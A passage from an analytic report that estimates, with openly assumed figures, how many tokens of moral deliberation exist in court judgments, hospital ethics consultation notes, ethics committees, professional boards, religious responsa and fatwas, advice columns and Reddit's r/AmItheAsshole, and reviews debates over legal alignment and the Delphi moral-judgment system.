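*Cruzan* is far from typical. Lissner's 3.4 million trial and bankruptcy rulings equal about a third of CourtListener's present total, and many will be short procedural orders. *Pile of Law* includes about 840,000 decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on veterans' claims for benefits, but only some 2,200 immigration decisions from the Department of Justice. The Board's decisions will usually depend on medical records and whether an injury dates from military service.

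No published classification seems to sort all American case law by area and also record which judgments weigh values, so the numbers in the table below are all assumed. The table divides 1,000 imaginary decisions by area of law and estimates how many in each area a strict reviewer and a generous one would accept as careful moral reasoning.

| Area of law | Decisions | Strict judge accepts | Generous judge accepts |
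|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, jurisdiction, bankruptcy and benefits | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Contract, property and tax | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| Criminal law and sentencing | 150 | 2 | 15 |
| Injury and employment | 90 | 2 | 15 |
| Family and guardianship | 40 | 4 | 15 |
| Constitutional rights and medical treatment | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14 | 75 |

On these assumptions, 1.4 to 7.5 percent of judgments qualify. The biggest uncertainty is how to treat ordinary disputes. A judge who decides whether a shopkeeper took reasonable care to clear ice from a step weighs one person's safety against another's burden, so a generous reader could call much of negligence law moral deliberation. A strict reader would object that the judge is applying a settled test and has no moral question to answer.

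If the qualifying judgments are of average length, they contain between 280 million and 2.3 billion tokens. They are probably longer, since the typical Harvard case fills six printed pages and Brennan's dissent in *Cruzan* begins after forty. At twice the average length, they would contain 0.6 to 4.5 billion tokens. If a fifth of that text is moral argument, the moral passages total roughly 100 million to 900 million tokens.

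Scholarly ethics contains an estimated 300 million to 2 billion tokens of moral deliberation. That estimate counts whole works, so the fair comparison is with whole judgments. On that basis, courts contribute about twice as much, although their total output is at least four times as large. Both estimates are rough enough that the two sources could easily be equal.

### The dispute over law as a guide to values

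*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) was an early proposal to use law for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for this in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They argue that people who disagree about morality can still accept a law as legitimate if it came from a fair and public process. The rules that AI companies write for their own models lack that legitimacy.

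Their other arguments bear more directly on text. Courts often have to give reasons, which outsiders can check. Precedents accumulate as real disputes test a vague rule, and each one makes the rule more precise. Company documents have far fewer worked cases. Kolt and colleagues note that the guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness" is a few short scenarios. Courts also have established ways to handle conflicts between values, such as asking whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose. Cases like *Cruzan* support this argument, because training on the full text exposes a model to what each side thought the other got wrong.

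One objection is that much wrongdoing is legal. A man who never visits his dying brother breaks no law, and no court will write about him. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a "lower bound" on good behavior. They also accept that breaking a law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience. So even a complete collection of judgments would cover only part of morality, and it would contain the least about friendship, kindness and ordinary honesty.

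Past injustice is a more serious problem for training data. More than 200 of the 362 years covered by the Harvard collection came before the United States abolished slavery in 1865, and judges in those years wrote careful opinions that treated people as property. Precedent can also prolong an old wrong because, as Caputo notes, it is meant to make judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Kolt and colleagues reply that a well-aligned AI system must clearly refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide, and that human rights law could help where national law fails. They concede that laws that are merely unequal in their effects are a harder case, and that an AI system free to choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. Their reply also depends on a moral standard from outside the law in question, which a model would have to learn from other text.

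The philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that judges reason well about morality. In *Do Judges Reason Morally?* (2008), he says it is misleading that Supreme Court opinions look like careful treatments of rights, in the measured tones of a university seminar, while legislatures sound like a cacophony. In *Judges as moral reasoners* (2009), he argues that even if judges are skilled at moral reasoning, their role and institution limit which issues and opinions they may consider, whereas a legislature can consider everything relevant. These limits can make the essential moral question harder for judges to find. Sadurski replies in *Rights and moral reasoning* (2009) that both sides of this debate wrongly assume that articulating constitutional rights takes a special moral capacity.

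Ronald Dworkin thought judges should interpret law in the light of moral principle, but one of his own examples supports Waldron's view. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* reports that he believed equal citizenship requires a decent minimum of housing, food and medical care, but held that American courts could not insist on this because doing so would not fit the constitution and past decisions. A judge who followed Dworkin could therefore write an honest, well-reasoned opinion against a claim she thought morally sound, and a model that took the opinion as a statement of her values would get them wrong.

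Waldron's criticism seems largely right about *Cruzan*, where the majority opinion is mostly about proof and who decides. But who may choose for someone else, and on what evidence, is also a moral question, and one that philosophers often leave out of their examples. Judgments therefore seem more useful for learning how to handle conflicting claims under rules than for learning what to value.

Researchers have started to test legal methods on models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts two techniques from American law to rules written for AI. One prompts the model with principles based on those judges use to interpret statutes, and the other rewrites ambiguous rules until models apply them more consistently. Both showed initial promise in reducing ambiguity, but a model can apply a bad rule consistently. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes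 how experts, members of the public and language models could build a collection of cases that express a community's values, to supplement written principles.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared precedents with written rules. People and language models decided whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities, or rated the toxicity of posts as two groups of people would. In one condition they used written guidelines. In the other they saw up to 15 similar past cases and marked which ones applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision. Decisions based on precedents matched the actual judgments of four of the five groups significantly better than decisions based on guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models.

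The precedents had to be binding. In those four groups, people who saw the same past cases but could decide as they liked did no better than with written rules. The past cases also gave only outcomes, such as "keep" or "remove", without reasons. Chen and Zhang's result is good evidence that examples convey a group's standards better than guidelines do, but the experiment did not test whether a judge's reasoning would add anything.

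## Opinions of ethics committees, professional boards and religious authorities

Hospital ethics committees in the United States handle questions like the one in *Cruzan* tens of thousands of times a year, but very little of what they write becomes public. National bioethics councils, professional boards and religious authorities publish much more of their reasoning, although many of their opinions concern fees, rituals or the wording of a professional code.

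### Hospital ethics committees

A hospital ethics consultation begins when someone involved in a patient's care asks for help with a conflict or doubt about values. For example, a daughter may want her mother's treatment to continue when the doctors think it is futile. The best figures come from two national surveys. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports the more recent one. The researchers drew a random sample of 600 of 4,687 general hospitals, and oversampled large hospitals because these handle most of the cases. At each hospital they looked for the person most active in ethics consultation, to ask them up to 105 questions. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals took part, and 372 of them continued to the detailed questionnaire. The researchers weighted the answers by hospital size and compared them with a similar survey that Fox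 and two other colleagues carried out in 1999–2000.

American hospitals perform an estimated 68,000 ethics case consultations a year, up from 35,000 in 2000. Among hospitals with a consultation service, the median was three a year and the mean 17, while one hospital reported 750. Nearly all the growth since 2000 came from hospitals with at least 400 beds. The survey respondents probably answered mostly from memory, so the total is approximate.

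*The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2024) covers 330 hospitals, which reported 9,759 consultations for 2021. Those with more than 500 beds averaged almost 160 each, about twice the average that Fox and colleagues found for hospitals of that size. Multiplying the 2021 averages by the number of American hospitals in each size group gives more than 110,000 consultations a year. But the hospitals volunteered their figures, and those with busy services were probably more willing to, so the earlier estimate of 68,000 is safer.

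Anyone involved in a case may request an ethics consultation in every hospital that Fox and colleagues surveyed, but in practice staff make nearly all the requests. *Informed Consent Challenges* (Habib, Naranjo and Langerman, 2025) analyzed 4,127 consultations held at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between 2014 and 2024. Doctors requested about half of them, and patients or the people deciding for them requested fewer than one in a hundred.

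About four people work on a typical case, usually as a small team rather than the full committee. Doctors and nurses make up nearly half of the people who do this work, and philosophers less than 3 percent. Only 8 percent have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, while 41 percent learned the work without formal supervision. The group recommends a single best course of action in 46 percent of cases and a range of acceptable options in 50 percent.

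Consultants keep an internal record of 91 percent of cases. The record is "a detailed case description or analysis" in 65 percent of cases and only a brief notation in 25 percent. They also write in the patient's medical record in 81 percent of cases. The survey put description and analysis in one category, so a record counted as detailed may contain no moral reasoning.

Whether a consultation note contains any moral deliberation depends partly on the form. *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes the form used by the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's hospital system for veterans. It has six fields, for the case, the ethics concern, the ethics question, the analysis, the recommendations and the plan. The German form described in *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* has places for the ethical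 question, the diagnoses, the patient's wishes and the recommendations, but none for the argument that connects them. *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes* (Childers, Marron and colleagues, 2023) combines three published methods into one outline, in which the consultant sets out the facts and the values of the people involved, identifies the principles at stake, and gives an overall assessment and a plan. A note that followed this outline would easily meet the four conditions for moral deliberation.

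The German records usually run to two to five pages, or 800 to 2,000 words at an assumed 400 words a page. Medical prose takes more tokens per word than ordinary English because of drug names and abbreviations. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, a study of emergency patients' records, the median patient in 2022 had 58,662 words of earlier notes, or 98,308 tokens, about 1.7 tokens per word. If the detailed American records are as long as the German ones, hospital consultants write 60 to 150 million tokens a year and would have written 1 to 3 billion since 2000.

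That is about as much as all the moral deliberation in scholarly ethics, though much of it is diagnoses and lists of relatives. The quality is also uneven. Only 19 percent of hospitals formally evaluate their consultation service, down from 28 percent in 2000.

### Why the notes stay private

Ethics notes contain some of the most sensitive material in a hospital. Relias Media's *Patients, Families Viewing Ethics Consult Notes in Real Time* mentions assessments of whether a patient is competent to decide and of the motives of the relative who decides instead. Privacy law restricts what hospitals may disclose about identifiable patients, and few families would want strangers to read such an assessment. In 2023, the Veterans Health Administration's consultants documented 1,498 consultations in a central database, but Kusterbeck reports that nobody outside the system can use it directly.

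Since 2021, American patients have had the right to read most of their clinical notes online as soon as they are ready. The public still cannot read these notes, and the change has made some consultants more guarded about what they write. Childers and colleagues report that some services put their ethics notes behind internal firewalls, and say it is unclear whether the law allows this. They also think it may sometimes be right to leave part of a consultation out of the record. Relias Media's *Should Ethicists Hide Consult Notes from Patients?* describes ethicists who avoid specifics in case a grieving family reads them, which leaves clinicians without the clear recommendation they wanted.

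Research ethics boards are even less visible. These boards, made up of scientists and at least one non-scientist, review plans for studies of people and decide whether the risks to participants are acceptable. American boards must keep minutes that summarize how they settled disputed points, and they send researchers letters asking for changes. They publish almost none of this because the plans describe unfinished and sometimes commercially valuable work. Worldwide, these boards may well write more than hospital committees do, but much of it concerns the wording of consent forms.

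### National councils and published cases

National ethics committees advise governments and the public on questions such as organ donation and embryo research. *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) identified 124 of them in 100 countries, although 41 mainly review research plans. The search included only documents available in English, French or Spanish, and found 1,108 publications from 1975 to November 2019 that took a position on a bioethical question. High-income countries produced 88 percent of these.

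The committees have published more than 30 documents a year since about 2000. If they have published 40 a year since the search ended, the total would now be about 1,400. British and German committees tend to write long reports, while French and Belgian ones tend to write shorter opinions.

Most national ethics committees publish little. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) is based on replies from 87 committees, which had a median of 15 members and two publications a year. Almost a quarter had made no recommendation to their government in 2017. About half decide only by consensus. Their members may argue as hard as the judges in *Cruzan* did, but an agreed text is less likely to preserve the losing argument in full.

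France's committee, the CCNE, is one of the oldest. It has about forty members and has published more than 150 opinions since 1983, according to CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026). AP-HP's *Tenir compte des origines des patients dans les données de santé* (2026) summarizes opinion 151, which weighs the medical benefit of recording patients' origins against the risk of profiling and stigma. CCNE's *Rapport d'activité* lists only five opinions for 2023 and 2024 together.

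The CCNE also organizes public debates before France revises its bioethics law. The 2026 round had 330 events and 20,000 participants, who must have spoken many millions of words about moral questions, but what remains is mostly summary. On transplanting animal organs into people, for instance, the CCNE reports that some participants saw a possible answer to the organ shortage, while others worried about animal welfare and the risk of disease. It doesn't reach a judgment, and says that the views are not its own.

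Medical journals publish commentaries on a small number of hospital cases. In the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) discusses a patient known only as XY and software that records conversations with doctors, and recommends ways to obtain the patient's informed consent. The journal is monthly and was in its 27th volume in 2025. If each issue has carried four such commentaries, it has published about 1,300, or 48 a year. At that rate, American hospitals perform more than a thousand ethics consultations for each commentary published.

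### Professional boards

Bar associations, the professional bodies for lawyers, publish opinions on what their rules of conduct require. The American Bar Association reached Formal Opinion 523 in May 2026, according to *New ABA Formal Opinion on agreements that allow a lawyer to withdraw* (2026). The New York State Bar Association reached number 1300 in August, and the State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions* lists one numbered 210 from 2026. The numbering suggests that these three series contain roughly 2,000 opinions, and all American bar associations together may have published 5,000 to 15,000.

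In California, anyone with an unanswered question can request an opinion, and a committee decides whether to write one. Most questions are narrow. For example, New York's opinion 1299 addresses whether a lawyer may charge a client for time spent explaining the bill. This raises a moral question about fairness, but the committee's task is to interpret the rules, so its opinion is more like an ordinary court judgment than an essay in ethics.

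Engineers have a smaller and more varied collection. The National Society of Professional Engineers created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The board's seven licensed engineers consider the facts of a case and explain how the society's code applies. The board has issued more than 650 opinions. The society's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* makes all the published opinions available, but keeps those from before 1980 only for historical interest because the code and the law have changed.

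The Board often reasons from its own earlier cases. A discussion reproduced in EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* cites the case of an engineer at a defense company who reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors. His employer rejected the reports, and the Board decided that he had no ethical obligation to keep pressing for a change of policy. The case concerns how long to keep objecting after the boss has said no, a choice that many employees face and few philosophers write about, though a reader may think the Board asked too little of him.

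### Responsa and fatwas

Religious authorities have answered individual questions for much longer. A responsum is a rabbi's written reply to a question about Jewish law from a person or community, and a fatwa is a Muslim scholar's answer to a question about Islamic law. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), which tests models on Islamic law, distinguishes fatwas from the established rulings of the schools of law because fatwas are more specific and are adapted to the questioner's circumstances. A fatwa is therefore more likely to show how a scholar applies a principle to a difficult case.

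Bar-Ilan University's *Responsa Project* is the largest electronic collection of Jewish religious texts. Press reports of its size differ. Globes' *Bar Ilan University's Responsa Project wins Israel Prize* gave 100,000 rulings and 160 million words in 2007, while The Forward's *A Wikipedia for Jews* gave more than 92,000 responsa and 210 million words. Both word counts include the Bible, the Talmud and many commentaries, so the responsa may account for only about half. If so, the average responsum is roughly 800 to 1,150 words long. The collection is not freely open. University of Bern's *Bar Ilan Responsa* describes over 400 volumes of responsa and says that readers outside the university's network won't have full access.

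Fatwas are easier to find online. IslamQA.org has over 90,000 questions from users with answers by Muslim scholars, according to *A Benchmark Dataset with Larger Context for Non-Factoid Question Answering* (2024). *SemEval-2015 Task 3* (2019), which describes a contest in matching questions to answers, uses an Arabic collection in which a question from June 2008 has the number 109,486. If the numbers run in sequence, that archive held more than 100,000 fatwas by then. Researchers collected such text automatically from several public archives for *SAHM* (2026), a test of models on Islamic finance.

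These collections mix arguments with brief replies. The medieval rabbi Meir of Rothenburg ruled that a man may not hit his wife. An encyclopedia article on the website Knowledge (XXG) quotes his reasoning: a man may not hit another man, whom he has no duty to honor, and he does have a duty to honor his wife. The argument is one sentence long, but a reader can follow the inference, question its premises, and apply it to other people whom one has a duty to honor. It includes no considerations on the husband's side, so by itself it falls short of full moral deliberation.

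The sample answer in *SemEval-2015 Task 3* responds to a question filed under funerals. The scholar says the practices are religious innovations or lead to false beliefs, and refers the reader to another fatwa by number. A reader who doesn't already know why innovation is wrong learns little from that reason. The fuller argument may be in the other fatwa, and a collector who separates the two documents will lose the connection.

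### How much of it is public

The table combines these counts with assumed lengths, using two to three tokens per word for Hebrew and 1.7 tokens per word for the mix of English and Arabic fatwas.

| Source | Documents | Assumed length in words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| National ethics committees | 1,400 | 10,000–30,000 | 19–56 million |
| Case commentaries in one journal | 1,300 | 3,000 | 5 million |
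| American bar associations | 5,000–15,000 | 2,500 | 17–50 million |
| NSPE Board of Ethical Review | 650 | 1,500 | 1 million |
| Bar-Ilan responsa | 92,000–100,000 | 800–1,150 | 160–315 million |
| Two large fatwa archives | 200,000 | 100–300 | 34–102 million |
| Total | | | 240–530 million |

Responsa and fatwas make up about four fifths of the total, and many of them concern ritual. *Sacred or Synthetic?* groups its questions under themes such as prayer, fasting, purity, pilgrimage, charity, and marriage and divorce, but only charity and marriage are mainly about how people should treat each other. If 10 to 25 percent of the religious text qualifies as moral deliberation, along with most of the committee reports, all the commentaries and a small part of the professional opinions, the public total is about 35 to 175 million tokens. Other fatwa archives and reports in other languages would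 raise that total, but probably still leave it much smaller than the 1 to 3 billion tokens in American hospital files.

### Releasing private records

Hospitals could release their ethics notes with identifying details removed. Habib and colleagues worked from notes redacted this way, but published only short quotations. One describes a son who did not want his father to learn that he had terminal melanoma, or to hear the word "hospice". Strangers could not identify the family from this quotation, and it raises a real moral question, but it leaves out the consultant's reasoning, which a collector of moral deliberation would want most.

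In another of their cases, a pregnant woman wanted to have her fetus tested for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. The disease ran in the father's family, but he had not been tested, so a positive result would reveal that he had it too. An editor could remove the names, dates and hospital without weakening the argument, but changing "Huntington's disease" to "a serious illness" would ruin it, because the conflict exists only if the disease is inherited. "An inherited disease" would preserve the conflict, but the father's relatives might still recognize him.

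The safest release of consultation records would contain no prose. *Developing Novel Tools for Bioethics Education* (Teti and Armstrong, 2025) describes a system that reduces each consultation to six codes, three of them for the ethical issues. A patient's refusal of treatment raises different questions when the code that follows it is for doubts about competence than when it is for religion and culture. Researchers could use such codes to count which issues occur together across hospitals, but the codes would not show why a consultant thought one consideration should outweigh another.

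Asking patients for consent would help in some cases, but many could not give it. Of the 137 Vanderbilt consultations about informed consent, 65 percent involved doubts about whether the patient was able to decide. The notes also describe relatives and staff, who have privacy interests of their own. Publication could also make future notes worse, since some consultants already write vaguely when they expect the family to read their notes.

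Researchers can avoid all of this by inventing cases. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested models on 60 fictional cases, which could be published because they described no real patients. But someone who invents a case usually decides in advance which facts matter, while a hospital consultant has to pick out the relevant facts from many irrelevant ones.

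Releasing a small number of carefully edited real cases therefore seems more promising than releasing a large number automatically. If hospitals released one consultation in a hundred, they would add 680 cases a year, about fourteen times the estimated number of commentaries in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Those cases would total only one or two million tokens, so people could check every case before publication.

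## Advice columns and online discussions of everyday dilemmas

Most moral questions never reach a court or an ethics committee. People ask friends and relatives, and for more than a century some have also written to newspaper advice columns. Since 2013 they have been able to ask a forum on the discussion site Reddit whether they behaved badly. This advice is plentiful and covers much of what case law leaves out, but most of it is short and gives few reasons.

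### Newspaper columns

Pauline Phillips started "Dear Abby" in 1956, and it still appears daily. Her twin sister, Eppie Lederer, wrote "Ann Landers" from 1955 to 2002. "The Ethicist", a weekly column in The New York Times Magazine, began in 1999, and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah has written it since 2015. The lengths in the table are assumptions and include the readers' letters.

| Column | Years | Columns per week | Words per column | Tokens |
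|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Abby | 1956–2026 | 7 | 500 | 17 million |
| Ann Landers | 1955–2002 | 7 | 500 | 11 million |
| The Ethicist | 1999–2026 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 million |

The three columns total about 30 million tokens. Hundreds of newspapers printed the same "Dear Abby" each morning, so the number of newspapers is a poor measure of the amount of distinct text. If English-language papers have carried a hundred long-running columns, each a third as long as "Dear Abby", those columns would contain about 570 million tokens.

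Nearly all of Appiah's columns would count as moral deliberation, because he usually sets out the competing claims before he reaches a judgment. A smaller share of the daily columns would count, since Phillips was famous for one-line answers and many letters to such columns are about etiquette or loneliness. Depending on how strict the standard is, 10% to 40% of all this text might count, which gives 57 to 230 million tokens.

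### How r/AmItheAsshole reaches a verdict

The best-known forum for everyday moral questions is r/AmItheAsshole. Its founder, the photographer Marc Beaulac, wanted to know whether he had been wrong in an argument with female coworkers about the office temperature. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* reports that a larger forum had repeatedly rejected his question. The encyclopedia article *r/AmItheAsshole* puts the forum's membership at 24 million in March 2025, but far fewer people take part. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.8 million visitors and 130,000 contributions a week in August 2026, or about one contribution for every 22 visitors.

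Someone with a question describes a conflict and asks who was at fault. Readers answer with one of five labels:

- YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the person who posted.
- NTA ("not the asshole") clears that person, usually by blaming somebody else.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames everyone involved.
- NAH ("no assholes here") blames nobody.
- INFO asks for more information.

Only labels in direct replies to the post count. Readers can also vote for replies they like. After 18 hours, a bot attaches a verdict to the post, and the author of the reply with the most votes earns a point toward a rank.

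The bot's data for November 2022 to early April 2023 contain 45,597 judgments. The published breakdown by label covers about 42,000 of them, of which 72 percent were "not the asshole" and 16 percent went against the person who posted. Only 5 percent received the label for cases where nobody is to blame, which is the most likely sign of a conflict between two reasonable claims. Many people who post seem to want reassurance about a question that most readers find easy.

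Posts drew about 140 comments on average, and the comment that ended up on top was written an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. That is long enough to read a few hundred words and write a thoughtful paragraph, but a reader who spends an hour on a reply will usually arrive after the winning comment, so speed helps a comment win more than care does. Moderators also took 445,160 actions in those five months, nearly ten for every judgment, such as removing comments and banning users.

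Chen and colleagues quote two comments that show the range. One reads, in full, "YTA, YTA, YTA. Every reply you make in this thread confirms it." The other answers someone who called a friend fat after the friend had called them a twig. The commenter acknowledges the provocation ("She shouldn't say those things, you're right") but still leans toward YTA because "that comeback was a little harsh". The commenter gives a consideration on each side and judges which matters more. A generous judge might just about accept this as moral deliberation, although the reply is only a few lines long and the commenter never explains why a provoked insult should be milder than the original.

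Comments on a post are also not independent judgments, because later readers can see what earlier ones decided. To test the effect of such information, Chen and colleagues had 2,159 people each judge two dilemmas from the forum. Some participants then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, but none of the arguments. These participants changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views.

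### What people ask about

*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the forum's questions. Yudkin and colleagues collected 509,230 posts from April 2018 to July 2021 and kept the 369,161 with at least five comments, along with 11.3 million comments that gave a verdict. After reading several hundred posts, they listed 29 types of dilemma. Then 1,227 people sorted about 5,000 posts by type, and a language model trained on their answers sorted the rest.

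The most common type, in 44 percent of posts, was doing something that a partner, relative or friend disapproved of. Failing to do what one of them wanted came up in 24 percent, and overreacting to someone's behavior in 36 percent. A post can belong to several types. About four fifths of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as a mother or a boss. Philosophers' examples and psychologists' experiments more often involve strangers.

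Commenters were hardest on dishonesty. On average, 45 percent of the vote went against people who had cheated and 43 percent against people who had lied, compared with 39 percent for those who had caused intentional harm. Being judgmental came third, also at 43 percent. Commenters were least harsh on people who had refused to do what someone close to them wanted, at 24 percent. People rarely ask a forum about serious violence, so these figures don't show that lying is worse than hurting someone on purpose.

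Reddit's users are younger than the general population, so Yudkin and colleagues also asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types in the two groups correlated at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. The forum therefore gives a fair picture of what worries Americans, but probably a less accurate one of what worries people in countries where obligations to parents matter more.

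### Moral talk in daily conversation

People think they discuss morality much more than they do. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touches on morality. Their answers averaged 21.5 percent across four ways of asking. For a second study, a phone app recorded short clips of sound from 542 other people at random times through the day. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7 percent. In a third study, a classifier trained on about 7,000 hand-labeled examples found moral content in 2.2 percent of 111,886 private Facebook posts.

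The comparison probably exaggerates how wrong people are. The survey covered whole conversations, but each clip lasts only a moment, so an hour-long conversation about a divorce could produce several clips with no moral content. The recordings also came from groups that happened to be available, including cancer patients with their partners and people who had recently separated.

On the other hand, the assistants interpreted moral content broadly. For example, they classed "I love you too sweet pea. I love you okay" as care. Talk that weighs reasons on two sides must be far rarer than 4.7 percent. The Facebook posts averaged 29 tokens, which leaves little room for more than one reason.

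Epoch AI's researchers attribute roughly a quadrillion tokens to messaging apps. If that text resembles these Facebook posts, about 22 trillion of the tokens have some moral content. Even if only one in a thousand of those belongs to real deliberation, that is 22 billion tokens, far more than philosophers have written. Developers can't access most of this text, so public forums are the nearest available substitute.

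### Scruples and Delphi

Researchers began turning the forum into training data around 2020. For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) drew 32,000 anecdotes from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019. The median anecdote had eight judgments. Their software searched each direct reply for a label such as YTA, counted the labels and left out the rest of the comment. The researchers wanted to train models to predict how a community would divide over a story.

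In one post, the author describes saying "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and closing the door. A friend thought the author should at least have let the salesperson introduce himself, but the author thought a quick refusal saved the salesperson time too. Seven readers blamed the salesperson and none blamed the author. The dataset includes only the story and these counts, so a model trained on it can learn whom the readers blamed but not why.

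In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released Delphi, a public system that would judge any situation a visitor typed in. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes a training set of 1.7 million judgments called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had supplied the judgments for earlier datasets. Much of the material came from r/AmItheAsshole, which provided all or a large part of three of the source datasets.

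Delphi's answers could change with context. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organization, and within days the website had a disclaimer. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful.

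In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued that better data would not have fixed Delphi. They pointed out that some of its judgments weren't moral ones, such as that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy. Their main objection was that a description of people's opinions becomes a prescription once a system uses it to judge new cases. Delphi answered "It's wrong" rather than reporting, as a survey can, that most people disapprove.

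They also objected to treating the majority view as the right answer. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and the majority may only share a prejudice, as majorities in some parts of Europe do about Roma. Societies gave up slavery through argument and dissent, which a list of verdicts leaves out.

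Other researchers had also mixed describing with prescribing. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology. They listed eleven, including those on Scruples and Delphi, that present some of their work as descriptive or applied ethics but end up judging new situations.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the later position of Delphi's developers. They describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of American participants, and say that publishing those judgments does not mean endorsing them. They concede that most of the crowdworkers were educated and white, and that Delphi has pervasive biases and little cultural awareness. They defend starting from examples by arguing that fixed rules break down in complicated situations, and that using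 many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values. Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 percent of unseen examples, compared with 79.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Jiang and colleagues also appeal to John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for moral principles by studying people's judgments of particular cases, and he later described adjusting principles and judgments to each other. Jiang and colleagues now favor combining principles with judgments of cases for machines, using general constraints to correct the errors of a model trained on examples.

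This reply answers the objection about prejudice better than the one about argument, because a constraint can overrule a biased verdict but can't supply reasons that the dataset never included. The appeal to Rawls is also weaker than it looks. In his 1951 paper, he wanted the considered judgments of competent people who had looked carefully into the facts, a standard that someone paid to label one-line situations would find hard to meet.

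Later work shows how fragile this kind of learning can be. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested a classifier trained on Moral Stories, one of the datasets behind Delphi. When he changed a few words in each story to flip the correct answer, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8 percent to as low as 51 percent, about the same as guessing. Two projects he describes tried to supply the missing context. ClarifyDelphi trained a model to look for circumstances that would change a verdict, and NormBank recorded the setting and the people's roles along with each norm.

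Researchers now also use the forum to test general-purpose models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025, and *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has models debate the 1,000 most disputed posts from the same months. Both studies chose recent posts to avoid ones the models had seen in training. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps material that Scruples discarded, pairing 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 with 684,360 replies, each with a verdict and the commenter's explanation.

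### How much advice there is

No one seems to have published a token count for r/AmItheAsshole, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. Yudkin and colleagues collected 17.8 million comments up to July 2021. The bot's data imply about 15 million comments a year in 2022–23, while the weekly figure from August 2026 implies fewer than 7 million contributions a year. If the yearly number since 2021 has been between those two, the forum now holds 54 to 99 million comments. At an assumed 50 words each, they contain 3.6 to 6.6 billion tokens. The posts, which average 411 tokens in Scruples, would add less than half a billion.

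r/AmItheAsshole therefore totals 4 to 7 billion tokens, at least as much as all the scholarly ethics in PhilPapers. At the 2026 rate it gains about 450 million tokens a year, although language models now write some of the new posts. In a year when it was Reddit's most popular forum, it produced well under one percent of the more than 2.5 billion comments that Fortune (2022) reported across the site.

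*A history of the advice genre on Reddit* counts about a dozen advice forums with a million or more members, including r/AmItheAsshole. The table assumes that each of the other eleven holds a quarter to a half as much text as r/AmItheAsshole, and that a smaller share of that text is moral deliberation, since people often ask for practical help with a breakup or a debt. All the percentages are guesses.

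| Source | Total tokens | Strict judge accepts | Generous judge accepts | Moral deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper columns | 0.57 billion | 10% | 40% | 57–230 million |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 4–7 billion | 1% | 10% | 40–700 million |
| Eleven other Reddit forums | 11–39 billion | 0.5% | 3% | 55 million–1.2 billion |
| Total | 15–46 billion | | | 150 million–2.1 billion |

The other Reddit forums make up most of the total and are its least certain part. Without them, the estimate for moral deliberation falls to between 100 and 930 million tokens. Including advice on other websites and in other languages would raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot.

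These figures treat every comment as a separate piece of writing, which may undercount the good moral reasoning in a forum. When readers split almost evenly over a post, different comments may give good reasons for and against blaming its author. If such threads make up a fifth of the text on r/AmItheAsshole, and a judge accepts them whole, the forum alone would supply 0.8 to 1.4 billion tokens. A strict judge would still reject these threads, because the third condition requires a writer to deal with the conflict, and in most threads each commenter argues for one side.

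## How much of this writing reaches training data

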